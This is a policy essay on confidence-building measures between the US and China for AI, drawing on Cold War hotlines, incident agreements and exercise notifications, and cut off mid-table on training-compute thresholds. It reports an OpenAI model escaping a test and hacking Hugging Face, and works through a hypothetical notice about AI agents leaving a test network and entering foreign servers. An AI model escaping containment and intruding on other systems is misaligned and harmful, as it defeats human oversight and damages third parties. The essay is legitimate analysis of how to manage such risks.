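In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, four of the participants (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) later focused on one measure. They proposed that states exchange the results of red teaming and evaluations, much as Russia was still sharing information about missile launches with the United States despite the war in Ukraine. Test results show some of what a model can do while revealing less about how its developer built it. They suggested starting with the signatories of an American-led declaration on military AI. This exchange could develop useful methods, but it would not reassure China, the most important rival, which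 has not signed the declaration.

### UNIDIR's survey of states

In late May 2024, UNIDIR invited delegates from selected UN member states, covering every regional group, to a closed workshop. Puscas had drawn up a list of ten measures, with 16 options for carrying them out. The delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for acceptability, meaning political feasibility, and for impact, meaning the good they expected it to do.

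The most acceptable option was a public commitment by states without a national AI strategy to write one, which scored 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Puscas suggests that this requires little political sacrifice from a government. Agreeing on principles for especially risky uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but only 3.2 for acceptability. These principles could include promises not to use AI for certain purposes.

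Regular talks between armed forces about scenarios that might escalate scored well for both acceptability (3.4) and impact (3.5), as did international work against misuse and proliferation (3.5 and 3.4). Track II exchanges between scientists and the voluntary publication of good testing practice each scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact.

The delegates were much less supportive of new institutions. A UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI came last, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact. A new international mechanism for discussing AI safety scored 2.8 and 3.1, whereas working-level exchanges between national experts on the same subject scored 3.1 and 3.3. Puscas cites staff shortages in small delegations and fear of duplicating existing talks as reasons. One view at the workshop was that states should avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

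Delegates also seemed more willing to help other states than to disclose their own practices. In a legal review, a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. Delegates rated training other countries' reviewers 3.3 for acceptability, and publishing an outline of their own review procedures 3.0. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons also scored 3.0.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Puscas does not give the number of respondents and calls the results illustrative. The workshop's confidentiality rule also keeps the participating states secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States or China took part. All the averages lie between 2.5 and 3.7, and in a small group one or two votes could account for a gap of 0.1. Participants' lack of enthusiasm for new bodies is easier to believe because it appears in two separate items and in the discussion. The list of measures did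 not include a hotline or declarations of computing power, so the survey provides no evidence about either.

### A European paper and the proposals of 2026

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) is a paper on military AI written for a consortium of European think tanks. It separates *capability-based* measures, such as data exchanges and verification, from *behaviour-based* ones, such as hotlines and regular dialogues. Romansky argues that behaviour-based measures suit AI better for now because inspectors and satellites can learn little about software. The paper counts at least eight international initiatives on military AI and autonomous weapons, including a NATO strategy and a UN resolution, and finds that only three explicitly emphasise exchanging practices.

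The paper's model is the EU AI Act, which sorts civilian uses of AI by risk and sets stricter rules for the riskier ones. Romansky suggests that states could sort military uses in the same way, consult companies and outside experts, and eventually create an oversight body, with UNIDIR convening experts as a first step. The Act is a weak precedent for rival states because EU members negotiated it within common institutions that can bind them, and because it excludes systems built only for military use. Romansky also counts arms control among the capability-based measures, which extends the term well beyond voluntary openness.

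Anthropic prompted the next round of proposals in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Brookings calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official US-China talks. Most proposals since then have listed cyberattacks near the top. The 2023 workshop had left out cyber risks because it considered them a subject for a separate forum.

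Brookings proposes that each government explain how it tests models before release and how it reduces the dangers it finds. It calls this safety work "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that neither side would make its own work conditional on the other's. Brookings also recommends that the right people attend the talks. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion moved to politics and trade. Carnegie proposes drawing on the expertise of frontier developers, who know the systems best, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

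*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's security centre, also proposes a joint technical working group, notices about vulnerabilities, and voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable. He criticises Beijing for not publicly setting out an agenda, which has left Washington to shape much of it.

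The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went further. It listed five results for the September talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI
- a working group on slowing frontier development
- a declaration that both sides should publish research on keeping models under human control
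- a joint statement by the two presidents.

It advised the Americans to open with a technical briefing on an incident earlier that year in which an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on that month resembles the first item.

### Where the lists overlap

None of these lists includes advance notice of training runs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this measure through a hypothetical US-China agreement under which each side would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The table compares this idea with the main proposals.

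| Measure | Who would act | What others would learn | Who includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline or emergency contacts | Governments | Cause of an incident and who authorised it | Shoker and colleagues; Xiao; Center for American Progress |
| Incident reports | Developers and governments | Failures and near misses | Shoker and colleagues; Puscas; Xiao |
| Testing methods and standards | Armed forces, developers, technical agencies | How a state or company checks its systems | CNAS; Shoker and colleagues; Puscas; Romansky; Brookings; Xiao |
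| System cards | Developers | A model's abilities, limits and test results | Shoker and colleagues |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Developers, officials, outside experts | How a model behaves under attack; how officials would handle a crisis | Shoker and colleagues |
| Shared datasets and evaluations | Developers | Safety tests and requests a model should refuse | Shoker and colleagues |
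| Provenance and watermarks | Developers; governments for their own material | Whether AI made a text, picture or recording | Shoker and colleagues; Xiao |
| Shared safety research | Scientists, developers, public funders | Ways to make models safer | CNAS; Puscas; Brookings; Center for American Progress |
| Talks between armed forces | Defence ministries | Doctrine and the expected behaviour of systems | CNAS; Puscas |
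| Codes of conduct and lists of unacceptable uses | Governments | What a state says it will not do | CNAS; Puscas; Xiao |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Developers, cloud companies, governments | Size and timing of training; use of chips | Daley |

Exchanging testing methods is the most widely shared proposal. Governments can accept it easily because they can describe how they test without revealing what they have built, and because both sides gain from fewer accidents. For the same reasons, accepting it is a weak signal of a government's intentions. Track II dialogues also have broad support and are already under way. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* describes Chinese and American experts quietly discussing loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and confidence-building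 measures.

A rival would learn much more from Daley's declarations, but monitors who checked them could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national-security work. The agreement Daley imagines would also forbid undeclared runs and have monitors check the declared ones, which makes it verified arms control rather than a confidence-building measure. Daley thinks warning appeals to states that expect any lead to be temporary, while a state expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to give it.

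### Disagreements over scope

Whether to start with military or civilian AI depends partly on which danger an author fears most. *AI and International Stability* and Romansky's paper concentrate on armed forces, where misreading a machine's behavior could start a fight. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* also deals with military crises, and separates measures that make a crisis less likely from those that limit the harm once one has begun. Puscas chose to cover international security as a whole. Xiao and the Brookings article on the 2026 talks give more attention to criminals, terrorists, and failures in commercial models. Xiao adds that protecting children and helping displaced workers may be the easiest subjects on which to show goodwill. However, agreement on those subjects would do little to ease military fears of a surprise attack.

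Talks limited to military systems would miss most frontier training, while talks limited to civilian systems would not cover later military use of the same models.

Authors also disagree about whether the talks should go beyond exchanging information. Brookings reports that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that would probably constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings considers both proposals too ambitious for the next phase. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* treats confidence-building at the talks as a first step towards testing and certifying all models, including Chinese open ones. Such certification would be regulation, since American platforms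 would have to refuse foreign open models that failed.

There is more agreement on keeping export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, off the agenda. McGuire wants tighter controls but would still exclude them from the talks. Brookings would also exclude them, and adds that safety talks should not become another way of holding back Chinese models. The Center for American Progress fears that arguments over chips and distillation would take up all the time. Shoker and colleagues observed in 2023 that export controls are not necessarily confidence-building measures and do not address how a state uses the technology it already has.

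Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, but does not ask to negotiate the existing controls. Even that request is hard to reconcile with keeping the two subjects strictly separate. Chinese officials may take a new restriction as evidence of American intentions, whatever is on the agenda, while American officials may see a pause as a concession made just to get a meeting.

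## Hotlines, rules for encounters and incident notices

The United States and China have jointly announced only two of the measures on these lists, a dialogue and a channel for incident notices. The dialogue requires little more than agreeing on dates and delegations. The channel is harder to set up because it has to work at short notice between officials who may suspect each other of an attack.

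If engineers in one country discover at three in the morning that an AI system has broken out of a test and into computers abroad, their government needs a *trigger*, a rule for deciding whether the event is serious enough to report. It also needs a named recipient who is on duty at that hour, understands the subject and can wake a minister. An agreed message format lets duty officers write and translate the notice in minutes, and makes them less likely to choose a word that sounds like a threat. A time limit matters because the sender will want to wait until the facts are complete, and by then the other side may have found the intrusion and drawn its own conclusions. The recipient should have to reply, if only to confirm receipt, because silence is hard to interpret. Regular drills help both sides find disconnected phone numbers and missing translators before a crisis. Each of the Cold War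 arrangements supplied some of these parts.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films, and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Text gave the leaders time to think and helped the translators to be accurate. Each government promised to keep its end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators exchanged test messages around the clock. The memorandum specified only that the link was for use "in time of emergency", and it did not require either side to reply.

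American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. To keep nearby Soviet forces from expecting an attack, President Johnson told Premier Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Nobody can know how Soviet leaders would have interpreted the flights without that message. Two days later, Kosygin used the hotline to warn that the Soviet Union might act militarily if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the fighting.

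In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on more precise rules for when to notify each other. Under their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each had to immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems. These duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The two governments would mainly use the hotline for urgent messages, and either could ask the other for information.

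The state that has an accident decides whether the accident meets this test, and has reasons to decide that it doesn't. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. American officers recognised the mistake within minutes, and from their point of view the risk had passed. After the news became public, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter about the danger of such errors. Soviet leaders were left to wonder what American forces had done in those minutes, and a prompt notice could have told them.

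### Rules for ships at sea

Rules for encounters can prevent accidents that incident notices would only report afterwards. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and their crews sometimes steered at each other to see who would turn away first. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their ships and aircraft behaved near each other. Ships watching the other navy had to keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision and use recognised signals to announce their manoeuvres. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not stage mock attacks on ships. The navies exchanged reports of collisions and other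 incidents through their attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Because these rules restricted conduct, the agreement went somewhat beyond confidence-building in the narrow sense, but it did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail on the high seas.

In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, reported that incidents had become far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. This was one navy's account of its own record, and the détente of the 1970s probably explains some of the decline. But relations had deteriorated badly by then, which suggests that détente was not the whole explanation. Both navies wanted to avoid losing ships, and because their own officers ran the yearly reviews, disputes mostly stayed out of politics.

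The rules worked less well when one side objected to the other's presence. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States asserted a right to pass through. China similarly objects to American surveillance flights themselves. The two countries agreed on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

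An AI version could cover uncrewed ships and aircraft, for which the CNAS paper suggested markings and areas to avoid. A drone can't answer a signal lamp unless its designers equipped it to, so both sides would have to agree on the signals before building the vehicles. A comparable rule for software agents might require them to identify their operator when they contact a foreign system. That could clear up innocent encounters, but an agent that has escaped from a test may not follow the rule.

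### Chernobyl and the risk reduction centres

Swedish workers gave the outside world its first clear warning of the Chernobyl disaster. On 28 April 1986, two days after the reactor exploded, they found radioactive contamination at the Forsmark power plant, over a thousand kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

By September governments had negotiated a convention on early notification through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It covers accidents at nuclear facilities, civilian or otherwise, including privately owned ones, that release or may release radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply details such as the assumed cause, the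 amount released and the weather as they become available. Every member names a contact point available at all times and must respond promptly when an affected country asks for more information. The IAEA runs exercises to test the system.

This arrangement had more of the necessary parts than any other of the period, and it is probably the best model for AI because it allows a state to report before it knows the cause. It still depends on the state's willingness to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there. Other countries could measure the ruthenium because it drifted across borders, but a dangerous failure inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad.

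The United States and the Soviet Union addressed the problem of staffing in 1987 by agreeing to open *nuclear risk reduction centres* in Washington and Moscow. Staff at the centres work around the clock and exchange notices in standard formats, at first mainly about missile launches. Leaders kept the hotline for crises. Exchanging routine notices keeps the staff in practice, and they can send an unusual notice without the alarm that a call from a president might cause.

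### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

American officials have repeatedly failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during crises. They could not get through in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to land on Hainan island. The US ambassador's calls went unanswered for hours, although the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents three years earlier.

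During the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks, so the refusal was a protest rather than a technical failure.

A duty officer with permission to confirm receipt might have helped in 2001, when Chinese officials may have been waiting for their leaders to settle on a position, but such an officer could not overcome a political decision to stay silent. Some Chinese officers also object to crisis mechanisms in principle, comparing them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On this view, a reliable hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. The objection is weaker for AI accidents, which either country could cause without intending to.

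### The AI channel announced in 2026

An earlier attempt at official AI talks, the Geneva meeting of May 2024, led to nothing lasting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames its staffing. It describes both delegations as diplomats and security generalists, whereas Brookings describes the Americans as technical experts. The channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

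Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent announced during the summit that the two sides would set up a protocol on keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Accounts differ on how firmly they agreed to further talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says the presidents agreed to launch them. Lim and Kok write that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Asia Society notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

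After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. That week, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described the talks as under way even while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

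On 25 September the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed the channel the next day in nearly the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Berkowitz reports that the White House had claimed the two sides agreed on the new term. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which raises the question of which channel they would use for an incident involving a military AI system.

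Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, and warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. A Xinhua account of the speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

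At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting, the kind of timing Xiao had asked both governments to avoid. The next day, Bessent described one of the trip's main achievements as an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, Lawder and Chiacu (2026) write in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the exchange on AI that both governments had promised for November.

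By early December, neither government was known to have opened the incident channel or sent a notice through it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the governments have left open

It is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report, as Berkowitz noted in September. Bessent's two descriptions also differ. One covers threats to national security, which could come from anyone's model, while the other covers a country's "own" models, so that giving notice is an admission. Open-weight models fit the second description badly. If a criminal in Brazil attacks an American hospital with a model that a Chinese company published, Beijing may know nothing about it and may not consider the model its responsibility.

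An American rule for deciding which models are dangerous may be of little help in defining incidents. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for identifying models with advanced hacking abilities, but the benchmark is secret because publishing it could reveal American cyber capabilities, as Asia Society explains. Washington is unlikely to share it with Beijing as a common threshold. The two governments could instead define incidents by their effects, such as unauthorised entry into computers in the other country, which each can recognise without knowing how the other tests its models.

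The United States and China have also not named a recipient for alerts. They had not publicly settled who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society describes the difficulty as a gap between expertise and authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other American agency, but cannot give companies orders. The Treasury has influence with the president, but its staff is small and has little background in AI. The National Security Agency has technical skill and influence, but a Chinese official might hesitate to send an accident report to a foreign spy agency. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces, and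 no body has clear authority to assess the risks of frontier models.

This problem looks easier to solve for a channel that carries urgent notices than for a full dialogue, because the person who receives a notice only needs to know whom to call and doesn't have to evaluate a model. The United States could use the State Department's risk reduction centre, which already has staff on duty at night, and both sides could find technical staff through the contact lists that states keep for cyber incidents.

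The governments have published no time limit, message format, duty to reply or schedule of drills. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, wants designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He argues that the two countries don't need to trust each other first and need only recognise shared vulnerabilities. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the two countries will use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok add that the plan lacks a role for private companies.

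### A notice about an escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model when some of its agents leave the test network and break into servers at a Chinese cloud provider. This case resembles the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which Lim and Kok attribute to a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. The table shows a notice Washington might send Beijing and the objections each government might have to its fields.

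| Field | Entry | Likely resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Real incident, not a drill. First notice, sent at 06:00 UTC. | Little from either side |
| Contact | Name and direct number of the American duty officer. | Beijing, if its staff need permission from senior leaders to call back |
| Event | AI agents left a closed test at about 01:00 UTC and entered outside computers without permission. | Washington, because the company could face lawsuits |
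| Authorisation | No US agency ordered or knew of the intrusion. | Washington, if an agency had helped with the test; Beijing, if a reply might seem to accept the denial |
| Systems reached | Fourteen servers, at the attached addresses. | Beijing, if asked to confirm what the servers hold |
| Developer and model | Company's name; an unreleased general-purpose model. | Washington, because this reveals an unannounced model |
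| Method of entry | Two software flaws, one previously unknown. | Washington, strongly, because others could exploit the flaw and its own spies may want it |
| Data copied | Some passwords; the company is still checking. | Washington, over liability; Beijing, over confirming a loss |
| Present state | The company stopped all known agents at 04:30 UTC. Other copies may be running. | Washington, because this admits a possible loss of control |
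| Request | Isolate the servers, keep their logs and confirm receipt within one hour. | Beijing, especially if Washington also asks to see the logs |
| Next notice | 12:00 UTC, or sooner if the agents reappear. | Little from either side |

If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into American servers, the two governments would swap many of these objections. Beijing would be reluctant to name the developer, especially if the Chinese military was a customer. Lonergan notes that China also sees AI risks as threats to regime and party security, so admitting a loss of control could be politically sensitive at home. American officials might avoid confirming an intrusion if doing so revealed how they detect them.

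The denial of authorisation is the most important line for preventing retaliation, but it is weak evidence on its own because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also deny it. The list of servers is better evidence, because a spy agency that disclosed every computer it had entered would lose its access to them. If Chinese technicians found previously undetected agents on listed servers and none elsewhere, they would have some reason to believe the rest of the notice. They could not be certain, since a spy agency might disclose fourteen servers to keep its access to a fifteenth.

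Washington could send the less sensitive fields within the hour and leave the developer's name, the model and the method of entry for later. The Chernobyl convention allows this staged reporting. Even so, the Chinese provider would need enough information about the unknown flaw to shut the agents out in the meantime.

Requiring governments to report an escaped AI system to each other within an hour would achieve little if the American company that built it took two days to tell Washington. By then, a Chinese provider whose computers it had entered might have found the intrusion, traced it to American addresses and reported an attack to Beijing. The time limit therefore has to start when the company discovers the escape, and each government would have to impose it on its own developers.

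## Advance notice of exercises, missile launches and training runs

A government that plans a military exercise, a missile test or a large training run knows about it weeks ahead and can tell its rivals calmly, whereas it can report an accident only after it happens, when time and facts are short. The governments have to agree on a *notification threshold* (the size or type of activity that requires advance notice), a lead time, the contents of the notice and the list of recipients. European governments have been adjusting these terms for troop exercises since 1975.

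### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

Under the Helsinki Final Act, an army could train with 24,000 troops without notifying other states, and the Soviet Union had to announce larger manoeuvres only if they took place within 250 kilometres of its European borders. The Stockholm Document roughly halved the threshold, doubled the lead time and covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). Governments lowered the thresholds again in 1992, partly because European armies were shrinking. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the current figures, from the 2011 version.

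| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required | Above 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Lead time | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host chooses | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
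| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check its data on its forces |

The Stockholm rules required the host of an exercise to state its purpose, the command in charge, the number of troops from each country, and the numbers of divisions, tanks, guns and helicopters. The host also had to give the area's coordinates and the dates of each phase. Every participating state, large or small, received the same notice. The host sent invitations to observers with the notice, and states had 21 days to reply, which left the host another three weeks to prepare for the observers.

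Each November, governments also exchanged a calendar of the following year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was on the calendar, or one with more than 75,000 unless they had announced it two years ahead. These two rules were constraints rather than openness measures.

The Stockholm Document exempted surprise exercises from its six weeks' notice requirement, and the exemption later caused a great deal of trouble. Armies sometimes hold these exercises to see how fast their troops can mobilise, and public notice would spoil the test. A state could therefore wait until the troops had started before telling anyone, and it had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours.

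### Exercises just below the limit

In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad ("West"). They announced 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers. About 10,200 of these were to train in Belarus, which notified other states on 2 August, 43 days before the start, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus*. Russia gave no notice of its own because it said no more than 2,500 troops would train on its territory.

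NATO (2017) cites estimates of 60,000 to 70,000 troops in the Zapad 2017 exercise, while The Strategist's *Zapad 2017* puts the total at about 48,000. Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) criticizes Western commentators for fixing on 100,000 and says the real number was almost certainly lower. The total depends largely on which of the drills under way across Russia that week are counted as part of Zapad. The Vienna Document allows this disagreement because it counts the troops in a single activity under a single command.

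The pattern in Russia's declarations is more informative than any single estimate. For its big exercises in the west and south, where the Vienna Document applies, Russia announced 11,900 troops in 2009, 11,920 in 2013, 12,500 in 2016 and 12,700 in 2017. In the east and centre, which NATO considers outside the document's scope, it announced 100,000 in 2014 and 95,000 in 2015. Western armies did admit observers to their larger exercises, including the American-led Saber Guardian in 2017, which involved some 25,000 troops, according to War on the Rocks.

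Even if states had counted their troops honestly, the rules would have missed some dangerous deployments. Russia declared 8,000 troops for its Kavkaz exercise near Georgia in 2008, but official Russian sources later gave 15,000, according to RUSI's *Zapad-2017*. The exercise ended on 2 August, the troops stayed near the border, and Russian forces moved into Georgia five days later. According to a history published by the OSCE in 2010, the deployments before the war were too small to require observers. Negotiators had set the thresholds for observation with Cold War armies in mind. Inspections were a poor substitute because states tended to use up the yearly quota of three in the first months of the year, leaving none for the summer.

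Russia also often used the exemption for surprise exercises. Its chief of staff counted 24 large ones by November 2017, some reportedly involving about 150,000 troops. NATO accuses Russia of using one of them to mask troop movements at the start of the Ukraine crisis in 2014. Russian officials replied that advance notice would defeat the purpose of testing readiness (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia’s retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*). That argument has some merit, but a state planning a surprise attack could also make it.

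### Ukraine's request in February 2022

The Vienna Document also lets a state ask a neighbour to explain unannounced troop movements. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to state the purpose, exact location and end date of its activities near the border, and to identify the units and equipment involved. Russia had 48 hours to reply, as Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE* reports.

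Russia sent a letter a few hours after the deadline. It contained accusations against Ukraine but none of the information Ukraine had requested, and a note stated that it was not part of the Vienna Document procedure, according to a Ukrainian spokesman in Suspilne's *The Foreign Ministry explained why they do not consider Russia's letter*. Russia's chief delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, told TASS that Russia would not attend the consultations because it was not carrying out any unusual military activity. Russia also stayed away from the meeting of all participating states on 18 February, six days before the invasion began. At that meeting, Ukraine put the Russian force at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, according to the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022).

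Russia had become less open over the preceding year. It refused to answer a similar request in spring 2021 but let Swiss inspectors visit two regions near the border. In January 2022 it turned down a Latvian inspection, citing Covid-19, and then stopped receiving inspectors. A state that declines a measure it accepted a year earlier gives its neighbours a reason to worry, though by then Russia's neighbours already had plenty of reasons from satellite pictures. Rosa-Hernández credits the Vienna Document with the smaller benefit of making it easier for Ukraine and NATO countries to call out the build-up in public.

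Russia stopped implementing the Vienna Document in March 2022 and a year later confirmed that it was withholding annual data on its forces. Its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that without trust, verification became a source of intelligence. Russia also complained that its delegation had learned of a large multinational exercise in France from the press. Most other participants still implement the document, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), so it now works mainly among states that do not expect to fight one another.

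### Missile and space launches

Notices of missile launches have had a better record than notices of exercises, perhaps because launches are harder to disguise. A government can describe 60,000 troops as several small exercises, but it cannot divide up a missile launch, and its rival's early-warning satellites will detect the flame.

In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, through their new risk reduction centres. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. For a submarine launch, the country need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which prepares the other side's radar crews without revealing the submarine's position. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it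 promised to keep sending these notices. Russia gives up very little by sending them, and an unexplained launch would endanger it as well.

The Hague Code of Conduct, opened for signature in 2002, extended advance notice of launches to more than 140 countries and to the rockets that carry satellites. China never joined, but in 2009 it made a separate agreement with Russia on notice of missile and space launches, which the two extended in 2020 for ten years. In September 2024 China also gave the United States some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, which the Pentagon welcomed. China seems to object less to giving notice than to joining a scheme that others designed.

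No equivalent of the 1988 agreement covers activity in space after launch. In 2013 a UN expert group, chaired by a Russian diplomat and including American and Chinese members, recommended that states warn one another of risky manoeuvres in orbit, dangerous re-entries and the deliberate break-up of satellites. In November 2021 Russia nevertheless destroyed one of its own satellites in a test without warning, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter from the debris. The United States responded by pledging not to conduct such tests.

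Even a timely notice can fail if the government that receives it does not pass it on. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, as planned. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating, and some doubt that it came close at all. Either way, a notice has to reach the people who might misread the event, not just the foreign ministry.

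### Notice of a training run

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) argues that confidence-building measures could make the military use of AI more transparent and predictable. However, companies rather than armies do most frontier training, and the United States and China have not agreed to notify each other of frontier training runs.

The natural measure of a training run is its training compute. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the developer gets 40% of that speed. Together they perform

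100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that rate the chips reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A 90-day run comes to about 3.1 × 10²⁶. The chips would pass 10²⁵ in just under three days.

Lawmakers have already chosen thresholds of this kind for their own purposes.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Time to reach it with the example chips | What the developer must report |
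|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | Tells the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of knowing that it will |
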